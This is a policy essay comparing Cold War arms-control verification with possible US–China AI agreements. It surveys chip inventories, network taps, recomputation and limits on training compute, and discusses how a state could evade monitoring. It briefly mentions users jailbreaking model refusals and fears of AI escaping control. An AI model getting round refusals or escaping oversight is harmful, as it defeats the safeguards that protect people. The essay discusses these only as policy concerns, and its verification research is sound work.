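Before Reagan took office, the treaty was delayed mainly for reasons unrelated to measurement. It first had to wait for a companion agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions, signed in 1976. Jimmy Carter then set both agreements aside because he wanted to ban testing completely.

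The Reagan administration's stated objection to a complete nuclear test ban was verification, but there is strong evidence that this objection served another purpose. CORRTEX works only if the other side announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside the bomb. It can't detect a secret test, so it would be useless for enforcing a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban inside the government saw these limitations as advantages, because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a ban.

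Later events also suggest that verification was not the real obstacle. In 1986 Reagan promised that if the two countries solved the treaty's verification problems, the US would negotiate step by step toward ending nuclear tests. They solved those problems, but when George H. W. Bush's administration sent the treaty to the Senate, it said that a further, unspecified period had to pass before anyone could consider more limits.

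Verification did help the treaty pass in the end, though. Whatever doubts senators had held about measuring Soviet tests, they approved the treaty 98–0 with the new rules attached, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*.

The harm done by the delay is harder to judge, because both countries had said since 1976 that they would keep to the limit anyway. Together they carried out about 500 tests before the treaty came into force. They mainly lost the exchange of data and, if van der Vink and Paine are right, some of the momentum toward a complete ban. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the US never used its new inspection rights on a Soviet test.

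### Inspections at any time and place

The administration made its boldest inspection offer in the talks on chemical weapons. In April 1984 Vice President Bush flew to Geneva with a draft treaty to ban the weapons worldwide. Under what he called an "open invitation", each country would have had to open any military or government-owned site to international inspectors at short notice.

He had a good reason for asking, because a plant that makes chemical weapons can look like one that makes ordinary chemicals, and some of the chemicals are similar. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Bush said countries needed to know whether the others had destroyed their declared weapons and factories, and whether they had declared everything. Hidden stocks and factories were the hardest part, and he thought only a new degree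 of openness could reveal them.

The offer was also lopsided, because the Soviet government owned nearly all of its country's industry, while most American chemical plants were private and would have been exempt. The Soviet negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, complained that the draft had created "major and hopeless tangles", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*.

It is less clear whether Washington expected this refusal. Reagan's secret directive, *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (White House, 1984), presents the proposal as a way to deter cheating. It also directs officials to work out how to protect sensitive American sites from the inspections. This suggests that Reagan took the possibility of acceptance seriously, but also that the US made the offer before knowing whether it could tolerate the inspections itself.

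In August 1987 the Soviets accepted mandatory inspections with no right of refusal, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology. That same month, Washington was retreating from its broadest demands in the missile talks, and it later did the same in the chemical talks. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a hostile account, lists the end of the "any time, anywhere" demand among the concessions that sped up the negotiations.

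The US signed the convention in January 1993, nearly nine years after Bush's speech. It lets any member demand an inspection of another, but the host can limit what the inspectors see. No country demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

The American demand for inspections at any time and place therefore failed twice for the same reason. It was easy to make while the Soviets were refusing, but once they agreed, American officials realised how many of their own secrets they wanted to protect. An American president who demanded unlimited inspection of Chinese data centres would have to be ready to accept Chinese inspectors at OpenAI and Anthropic.

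### How Russia broke the missile treaty

Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban had no end date. By about 2008 Russia was testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, that violated the ban.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but kept the flights under 500 kilometres, where the treaty did not apply. By combining two kinds of test that could each pass as legal, Russia developed a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

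American intelligence agencies pieced together the evidence on the 9M729 missile without inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation, and gives the development of a banned type of missile as an example. If he means the 9M729, it was detected mostly through national technical means and other intelligence. Extending the old inspections might not have helped much, because the Americans had been monitoring the factory gate at Votkinsk, and the company behind the 9M729 was in Yekaterinburg, hundreds of kilometres away.

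Detecting the violation did not bring Russia back into compliance. The US raised the missile with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and went on to deploy the missile, later insisting that its range was only 480 kilometres. Trump announced in October 2018 that the US would leave the treaty, which ended in August 2019, about eleven years after the first tests.

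Russian officials had complained as early as 2005 that the treaty bound only two countries while others, including China, built such missiles freely. Some American hawks agreed. In 2011 John Bolton, later Trump's national security adviser, co-wrote an article arguing that the US should leave unless at least China, Iran and North Korea joined. So by the end neither government was strongly attached to the treaty, and better evidence of cheating would probably not have saved it.

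The treaty still eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and kept Europe largely free of them for decades. But it is little reassurance to anyone worried about breakout with AI. The US could spend years arguing about the 9M729 because one new missile did not threaten to decide the contest between the US and Russia.

### What is different about AI

Inspectors can count AI chips, as they can missiles, but an agreement on training would depend on what the chips are doing. The closest parallel in 1987 was at Votkinsk, where a banned missile and a permitted one had a nearly identical part. Inspectors could deal with that by checking what left the factory, but physical shipments out of a data centre don't show what its chips have been doing.

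The chemical weapons talks are a closer comparison because, as with AI, the same equipment could serve a legal or an illegal purpose. They took much longer than the missile talks and ended with weaker inspection rights than the US had first demanded.

Rough parity also made the missile treaty safer. Each side kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, which Bohlen and colleagues call "strategic insurance". If the Soviets had hidden 50 SS-20s, the US could still have destroyed the Soviet Union. A country that secretly trained a far more powerful AI might leave its rival with no such insurance.

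The Soviet Union had more of the missiles that the treaty covered, and it gave up more. The US leads in AI computing power, so if China asked for equal limits, the US would be in Gorbachev's position of being asked to give up more. Hawks who admire Reagan's treaty do so partly because the Soviet Union made the larger sacrifice.

The last difference is that the basic tools already existed in 1987. The US had been photographing Soviet missile bases from space since the 1960s. The inspection rules were new, and Bohlen and colleagues say the negotiators were "working from whole cloth". But the inspectors mostly had to count missiles, measure them and watch people destroy them, so Washington and Moscow could go from the first detailed American proposals to a signed treaty in nine months. Negotiators of an AI agreement could perhaps write the rules just as fast, but they would rely on tools that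 are still immature.

Baker is fairly optimistic that preparation could close this gap. If researchers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments set up a limited system that they can expand later, he expects the main difficulties to be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. He points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The US and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of the more important long-range missiles.

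Time magazine had called the missile treaty "little more than a sideshow" to the problem of long-range weapons. Its minor role may have been part of its value, since both sides could learn how to inspect each other while a mistake would do little harm. A first verified AI agreement modelled on it would cover something that neither country considers decisive, and would probably disappoint the people who most want a limit on superintelligence.

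## Whether a promise of verification changes hawks' minds

Reagan's missile treaty can't show whether inspections win over hawks, because it also offered good terms and came from a president they trusted. Similarly, a hawk might come to support an AI agreement with China because inspectors could check it, because he trusted the president who proposed it, or because he had begun to fear AI. Advocates who promise verification are counting on inspections to persuade hawks. If the president's reputation or the fear of AI matters more, they would do better to find a hawkish sponsor or to brief hawks on incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

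### Why senators trust a hawk who signs

People often say that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China in 1972. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why this might be true of arms control. Senators usually know less than the president about whether a treaty is safe, so they look at what kind of president is willing to sign it. In their model, a politician values the country's situation at

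(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

where m is the share of its resources that the country spends on its military, f is the adversary's share, and g is how much the politician cares about military strength. A hawk has a higher g than a dove. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else, and the second is the influence that comes from being strong relative to the adversary.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country spends 15% and its adversary 10%. A treaty would cut these to 12% and 5%, but an adversary that cheats would stay at 10%.

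| | No treaty | Adversary complies | Adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dove (g = 0.4)** | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| **Hawk (g = 0.9)** | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.37 |

The hawk is worse off than before if the adversary cheats, so he signs only if he expects it to comply. The dove is slightly better off even if the adversary cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway, so a doubtful senator learns very little from the dove's signature.

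A dovish president can get around this by persuading a respected hawk in the Senate to vouch for the treaty. The hawk can demand concessions in return, usually more money for weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and her co-authors call these concessions the ratification premium.

The model does not treat verification as a separate factor. In it, a treaty is either safe or unsafe, depending on the adversary's intentions, its general trustworthiness, and how good the monitoring is. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how many votes an inspection clause would win.

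### A weakly verified treaty that passed easily

The historical cases in the same article add a little evidence. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each signed a treaty with Russia, and the two treaties set fairly similar limits on long-range nuclear warheads.

| | Bush's treaty (SORT, 2002) | Obama's treaty (New START, 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployed warheads | 1,700 to 2,200 | 1,550 |
| Verification | No new inspections; it relied on those of a 1991 treaty | A new inspection system |
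| Senate vote | Unanimous | 71–26 |
| Republicans in favour, of those voting | 100% | 32% |
| What the president gave hawks | Very little | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons |

Obama had a harder time than Bush getting his arms treaty through the Senate, even though it had stronger verification, which suggests that verification wasn't hawks' main concern. The senator who complained most about verification in Bush's treaty was a Democrat, John Kerry, who called it as "flimsy" a treaty as the Senate had ever considered. The Senate voted 50 to 45 against his attempt to strengthen it.

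The new inspection system in Obama's New START treaty gave senators more to examine, and opponents accused him of compromising on the technology for checking compliance. But some said openly that they objected to Obama himself. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively. The administration tried to win over Jon Kyl, the Senate's leading Republican sceptic of arms control, in at least thirty exchanges before he came out against the treaty. It then found another Republican, Bob Corker, to vouch for the treaty.

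The two Senate votes are hard to compare. Inspections under the 1991 treaty were still running when the Senate approved Bush's treaty, so he could do without new ones. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, and by 2010 Republicans had a stronger partisan motive to deny a Democratic president a success. With only two treaties, nobody can tell how much each of these differences mattered.

The other pair comes from the 1970s. Nixon's first agreements limiting nuclear weapons passed the Senate 88–2. Jimmy Carter's follow-up, SALT II, needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat. Nunn had concerns about verification, but he mainly demanded that defence spending rise by at least 4 to 5% after inflation, rather than the 3% Carter had asked for. In December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4%.

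A few weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate. The invasion had changed what senators thought of Soviet intentions, even though Soviet missiles were no harder to count than before. By then, no increase in defence spending could win enough votes.

Verification played some part in the treaty's troubles. In August 1979 a dispute broke out over a Soviet brigade in Cuba that American intelligence seemed to have overlooked. The apparent failure made senators worry more about whether the US could catch cheating, and it delayed their hearings. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted that month.

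This is evidence about officials, though it concerns nuclear weapons, not AI. It suggests that a Democratic president who negotiated an AI agreement with strict inspections would still have to offer hawks something in return for their votes. The obvious concession would be tighter chip controls. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama promised more defence spending, but Beijing objects to chip controls at almost every meeting. The concession that wins Senate approval could therefore lead China to abandon the agreement.

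### What voters forgive a hawk

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used a series of survey experiments to look for the same advantage among voters. They had described one of the experiments in a shorter article (Mattes and Weeks 2018). In April and May 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary President Richards, who takes office in a future where relations with China are very tense and the two countries are at odds in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether Richards had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, whether he was a Democrat or a Republican, and whether he made a peaceful gesture, by withdrawing troops and cancelling Arctic exercises, or left things as they were.

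The gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points when a dove made it, but by only 12 when a hawk did. Participants were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when it came from a hawk. They were also more likely to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

The researchers then told participants how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost popularity, and the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk was more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular.

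That last result should worry anyone who relies on verification alone. Inspections are supposed to reassure people that the other side will behave well, but these participants held the gesture against the dove even though they knew China had behaved well.

Still, the experiment did not test verification. Richards made a one-sided gesture, so there was no Chinese promise to check, and no participant read about inspectors. The participants were also ordinary citizens, who may react differently from a senator or a Pentagon official.

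Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that hawks who make peaceful gestures may be at a disadvantage with the adversary, which could offset their advantage at home. Washington tightened chip controls in November while talking to Beijing about AI. That could reassure an American hawk, but it might also give an official in Beijing reason to doubt that Washington wanted to cooperate.

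So neither study isolates the effect of verification. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that does so for an AI agreement, although one would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could show hawkish officials or congressional staff the same agreement with or without inspections, proposed by a hawk or a dove, and with or without a briefing on the dangers of AI. By comparing responses to the eight versions, they could learn how much each factor matters and whether, for example, inspections persuade only people who have had the briefing.

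### Polls that leave out the inspectors

The most encouraging poll for advocates comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted in May, 77% of 750 Republican voters supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, 9% opposed it and 14% were unsure. Rocco's announcement for the group, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, presented this as Republicans wanting Trump to negotiate with China on AI.

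The question described a deal much easier to like than a negotiated agreement. In the deal it described, Trump could "force them to agree to American rules", which would keep AI away from terrorists and nuclear weapons and ensure that America set the global standard. America would make no concessions to China in return. The question did not mention inspections, and it combined two of the possible causes of a hawk's support by naming a president whom most of these voters support and listing some frightening dangers.

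The same poll did ask about checking American companies, and about 85% supported independent audits to verify that advanced AI systems are secure. Republican voters evidently don't object to verification itself, but an audit of OpenAI wouldn't show whether a Chinese lab was cheating.

Other polls ask voters to choose between safety and beating China. One, reported in *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), divided Trump's voters by whether they identified with his MAGA movement. Among MAGA voters, 42% put safety first and 42% wanted AI as fast as possible to beat China. Among Trump's other voters, 54% put safety first even if China developed AI faster.

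Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of voters in an April survey chose stricter rules over keeping the lead over China, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for American leadership in a survey of 2,000 people. These results are compatible, because someone can think the lead is very important and still give it up to avoid something worse.

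The even split among MAGA voters is the most interesting result for supporters of verification. Those who chose speed did so when the alternative was letting China get ahead. A verified limit is supposed to prevent that by making China slow down too. Some of these voters might well accept such a limit, but nobody asked them about one.

Even a favourable answer might not influence Congress much. Shortly before the Senate voted on Obama's treaty in 2010, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported it, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Voters who barely know that a treaty exists are unlikely to punish a senator over its inspection clauses.

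### Congress and the president in 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump's summit with Xi, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen wrote to Trump, asking him to seek a formal AI agreement with China and consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced AI. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), the senators compared the task to US–Soviet arms control and wanted both governments to work on technical ways of checking compliance. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms".

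This is solid evidence that members of Congress who want an agreement also want to verify it, but not that verification wins over opponents, since no Republican signed. A few days earlier, 26 House Democrats had sent a separate letter urging AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so these groups could not pass one without many Republican votes.

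Some signatories are quite hawkish on chips. Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter and, the same day, joined the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, at a news conference about the summit. Schumer was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described this as Democrats pressuring a Republican president over China. So Trump can't assume that every Democrat would welcome whatever he signed. Van Hollen and other Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had complained that Trump's Beijing summit in May advanced no important American objective.

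Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, said on 14 September that Reagan and Gorbachev had reached a nuclear agreement to prevent a war, and that to keep AI under human control "Trump and Xi must do the same." His argument rests on the danger. He also appealed to Trump as the man to make the deal, calling him a "great deal maker", a phrase Common Dreams used in the headline of *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). If the studies of hawks and doves are right, Sanders is sensible to want the treaty to be Trump's rather than his own.

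Trump does not seem to want it there. Two days before the summit, he told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reported. On the day of the summit, he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). He has also called the fear of AI a hoax, according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). These objections are not about Chinese cheating, so better inspections would not address them.

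Trump's view of the danger has varied. In a Fox News interview before the May poll, he said there should be some safeguards to stop uncontrolled AI agents from undermining the financial system. His administration also temporarily kept two powerful American models off the market while it assessed their risks. Bush's experience suggests that if Trump became alarmed again and wanted an agreement, he might get it through the Senate without very strict inspections. Verification would then matter more for enforcing the agreement than for winning support for it.

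Other Republicans in office have said little about verified limits. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters in September that Congress could guard against the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead." He was talking about American law, not a deal with China, but his condition was that America keep its lead. Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't is closer to an objection that verification could address, but he hasn't said he would support a pause if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped.

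### A China hawk who wants a treaty anyway

Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst with a reputation as a China hawk, is the sort of person advocates hope to persuade. In the summer of 2026, he said that the US would have to consider a treaty with China. He made the remark on a podcast he hosts with Andrey Kurenkov, probably in the episode recorded on 1 July that Kurenkov (2026) later posted. *The coming US-China rapprochement*, a July article in Robert Wright's NonZero newsletter, quotes the remark and reconstructs his reasoning.

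Harris starts with the two models the administration had held back, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Companies train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, tricks that get around the refusals. Harris considers it "100 percent guaranteed" that China will find ways to jailbreak the most powerful American models once they are released. Washington therefore has good reason to delay them. But if it routinely delayed releases, American companies would lose money and progress, and China could use the time to race ahead.

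Harris sees two ways to prevent that. The US can have a treaty with China that is "enforceable and verifiable", or it can "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI. He calls the second option sub-threshold warfare, meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war. He says making a treaty verifiable would be "very hard".

So Harris didn't become interested in a treaty because someone had shown him that verification would work. In February, on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, the host summed up by saying Harris thought the two countries lacked the trust and coordination mechanisms to address the problem together. Nobody built those mechanisms in the next five months, but Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and its hacking ability clearly worried him.

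This fits the idea that danger matters more than verification, but Harris is one commentator, not an official. Wright chose him as an example because he hopes other hawks will follow. The February summary is also in the host's words, and the host doesn't say that Harris opposed a treaty at the time.

Verification still matters a lot in Harris's argument. The danger convinces him that the US must do something about China's AI, but what he thinks it should do depends partly on whether a treaty can be verified. If he concluded that it couldn't be, his reasoning would leave sabotage as the alternative, which is close to a conflict. Research on verification could therefore affect which option a hawk like him supports.

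The two hypothetical hawks from earlier, one who feared Chinese cheating and one who preferred an American lead, show how fear of losing control of AI might work together with verification. Suppose both become convinced that AI could escape anyone's control, and each subtracts 2 points from an outcome's score for every country racing.

| | Confidence in China needed before | Confidence in China needed after |
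|---|---|---|
| **Hawk who fears cheating** | 86% | 57% |
| **Hawk who wants the lead** | No level is enough | 80% |

Verification is now useful to the hawk who wants the lead, because good inspections might raise his confidence from 60% to 80%. It was useless to him before, so an advocate who began with inspections would have wasted her time.

It matters whose AI the hawk fears. If he thought only Chinese AI was dangerous, he would subtract the same 2 points for Chinese racing whether America raced or held back, and the confidence he needed wouldn't change. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, fear loss of control but still want America to go faster. Harris is easier to persuade to support a treaty because he worries about China misusing American models.

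## Which limits on AI could be verified today

Harris and McGuire both doubt that inspectors could easily verify an AI treaty, and even people who want to build verification tools admit that most of the tools aren't ready. Ammann and Dalrymple write in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that today's AI technology offers no trustworthy way to check systems while protecting privacy.

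How much new technology an agreement needs depends on what it limits. Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once, but nobody has shown that they could reliably tell what 30,000 chips were calculating last month.

| Limit | What inspectors must find out | Possible now, or with small changes | In testing | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chip inventory | Where every AI chip is | Sales records, site visits, cameras | Devices that detect when someone moves a server | Secure location reports from every new chip |
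| Cap on training compute | What the chips did for months | Inspectors reading logs and code on site | Network taps, power estimates, repeating samples of the work | Processors that block forbidden training |
| Existing models only | Which model produced each answer | Slow connections between groups of chips | Taps and repeated samples on a few servers | The same for a full-size data centre |
| Ban on certain research | What researchers are working on | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | AI auditors that read private files | A list of approved training methods |

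### Equipment, people and physical access

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", to check rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months:

- security features inside AI chips, which could keep a reliable log of what each chip does
- network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange
- analog sensors, which measure things like power use
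- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Any one of the six layers, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater facing all six would have to defeat every one. Baker and colleagues treat satellite photographs only as a supplement.

The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The layers that rely on equipment could give much more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but engineers haven't yet built or tested many of these solutions.

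*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests letting inspectors in as a shortcut. A chip that reports its own location needs a secret key that even the government holding the chip can't extract, but an inspector on site can count chips without one. Working out what a chip is doing is hard from power readings alone, but easier if inspectors may look at the code for a while.

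Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even very soon. But most of the methods in their report need years of research first, and verifying agreements sooner would require governments to admit foreign inspectors, who might learn secrets. Both wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence and would like verification to be possible. That makes their admission that most methods aren't ready more believable.

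### A declared inventory of chips

The simplest limit would require each country to list its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately.

Finding chips that a country has left off its list is harder. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a hidden building may be hard to spot. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would combine supply-chain records with mandatory reports, power-consumption data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.

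They would also track down the chips that companies have already sold. New chips may soon make up most of the world's computing power, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. An inventory that is 99% complete could still miss enough chips to matter. The 100,000 smuggled chips in Beall's estimate would be enough to fill the imaginary data centre described at the start, which could reach 10^26 calculations in 29 days.

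Chips could eventually help verify their own locations by answering signals from servers around the world. The time a chip took to reply would show roughly where it was. The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check, according to *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Hawks want the bill to stop smuggling, but it could also help develop part of the technology that an AI agreement needs. It would not reassure Beijing about chips in the United States unless Washington shared their locations too.

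### A cap on training compute

An inventory shows what a country could do with its chips, but verifying a cap on training requires knowing what it actually does with them. A calculation leaves no physical trace in a chip like those nuclear inspectors can often measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recalls that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons each missile emitted.

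What helps inspectors is that a very large training run is hard to finish quickly or cheaply. Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10^26 calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do 9.9 × 10^14 calculations a second at its peak. If training uses about 40% of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

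A developer with 30,000 chips would need about 97 days to finish the run. With 1,000 chips it would take almost eight years, so a cheater who wants to finish soon needs a big site. The 30,000 chips would cost nearly $1 billion at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price implied by MIRI's draft. A project of that size would also use a lot of electricity and employ many people who might talk, and inspectors would have about three months to notice it.

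MIRI's draft sets much lower thresholds, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. It also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The last column shows how long the largest unmonitored group would need to reach each threshold, under the same assumptions as the example above.

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time for 16 H100s |
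|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run | 18 days |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of an existing model | 6 months |
| 10^24 | Ban on training a new model | 5 years |

The ban on new models would be difficult to break with a few unmonitored servers. The approval rule is much easier to break, since a small company could exceed 10^22 calculations in less than three weeks without anybody seeing it. The draft would ban some training that companies were already doing in 2025. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, four times the limit.

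### How the evidence would fit together

Suppose China declares a data centre with 30,000 chips and says that it only runs approved models. American officials could check this in seven steps, though several depend on equipment that isn't ready:

1. **Chip records.** They compare the declaration with records of chip production and sales.
2. **Satellites.** They check that the site's power lines and cooling suit 30,000 chips, not 60,000, and look for sites that China hasn't declared.
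3. **Inspection.** Inspectors count the chips, install cameras and make sure that every cable leaving the monitored area passes through a network tap.
4. **Network taps.** The taps copy the traffic and calculate a "hash", a short fingerprint of the data. Anyone who has the data can recalculate its hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The Americans receive only the hashes, and the data centre keeps the data.
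5. **Recomputation.** Later, the Americans choose some hashes at random. The data centre has to give the matching data to sealed computers on the site, which repeat the calculation and check that it was allowed. If the data centre can't produce matching data, it fails the check.
6. **Accounting.** Inspectors estimate from power use and other measurements how much work the chips did in total. They subtract the work they have confirmed, and see whether the rest could hide a forbidden run.
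7. **People.** Whistleblowers and interviews provide a separate check on all of this, including on chips that the equipment never saw.

The taps and recomputation come from a plan by MIRI's Naci Cankaya. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, explains why inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false record is

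1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If 0.1% are false, it takes about 3,000 checks to have the same chance. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. These figures assume that the sealed computers always recognise a false record.

Sampling can't find work that left no record, so inspectors also need to account for how the chips' time was used. If they can explain 95% of it, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 1,500 chips running continuously. Those chips would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations, so the unexplained time would be of little concern for a cap at that level. But the same chips could perform 10^24 operations in 19 days. To rule out a run of that size over a whole year, inspectors would have to explain about 99.7% of the chips' time.

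A country with 20 such sites would also have 20 times as much unexplained work. If all of it went into one training run, the run would again take 30,000 chips 97 days. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres and add up the unexplained work at all of them.

An honest recomputation may not match the original exactly, because AI chips round their results and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya has shown with one small model that a computer can reproduce the original rounding if the operator records details such as how many requests the chips handled together. In a comment on the online version of the plan, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reader objected that requiring this for all training would be a "re-engineering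 nightmare" and expected both honest and forbidden work to move to unmonitored chips.

Even if inspectors can repeat a computation exactly, a failed check might result from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in their software. Cankaya wants tests to measure how often false alarms happen, and an agreed procedure for investigating failed checks. Without that procedure, a cheater could blame every failure on a malfunction.

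The two countries would also have to trust the sealed computers. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have managed it only for very simple devices. So in Cankaya's plan, the US, China and a third party would each supply a computer. All three would repeat the same work, and no answer would leave the room unless their results matched. Both sides would then have to trust only simple optical parts, such as fused glass fibres that send the same light to each computer. Inspectors can examine those parts under a microscope.

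Cryptography might one day replace the sealed computers. A zero-knowledge proof would let a data centre prove that it ran a certain model without revealing anything else. But in a test that Cankaya cites, one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a fairly small language model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Processors attached to AI chips could also block a forbidden run before it finished. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a version whose rules could be changed only if both governments approved, and which would disable the chip if somebody tampered with it.

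### A rule that chips only run existing models

If a data centre may only run finished models, any new training is a violation, so inspectors don't have to measure how much took place. This rule is also easier to check than a cap on training because running a model and training one move data differently. When people use a chatbot, small questions and answers pass in and out of the building, whereas during training the chips inside exchange enormous amounts of data with one another.

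In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping a data centre's external connections would add less than 0.01% to its cost. Tapping the optical cables inside would add roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, and those taps would probably have to sample the traffic rather than record all of it. Much of the equipment already exists. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya suggests that a first demonstration cover only finished models.

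But an ordinary tap isn't designed for one government to use in a rival government's building. An Oxford paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposes a tap that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. It estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Scher and Thiergart also propose a simpler method, in which inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers, but not the data that groups would need to exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors could enforce this by watching the cables, without seeing any code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes.

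This works much better for a high threshold than for a low one. On the assumptions used above, 128 chips would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 calculations, but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24.

Amodo, one of two companies now building pilots, is combining taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its method, DiFR, tests statistically whether an answer came from the declared model, so the repeated calculation doesn't have to match exactly. Amodo is also studying power use and how to wipe a chip's memory so that nothing undeclared survives there.

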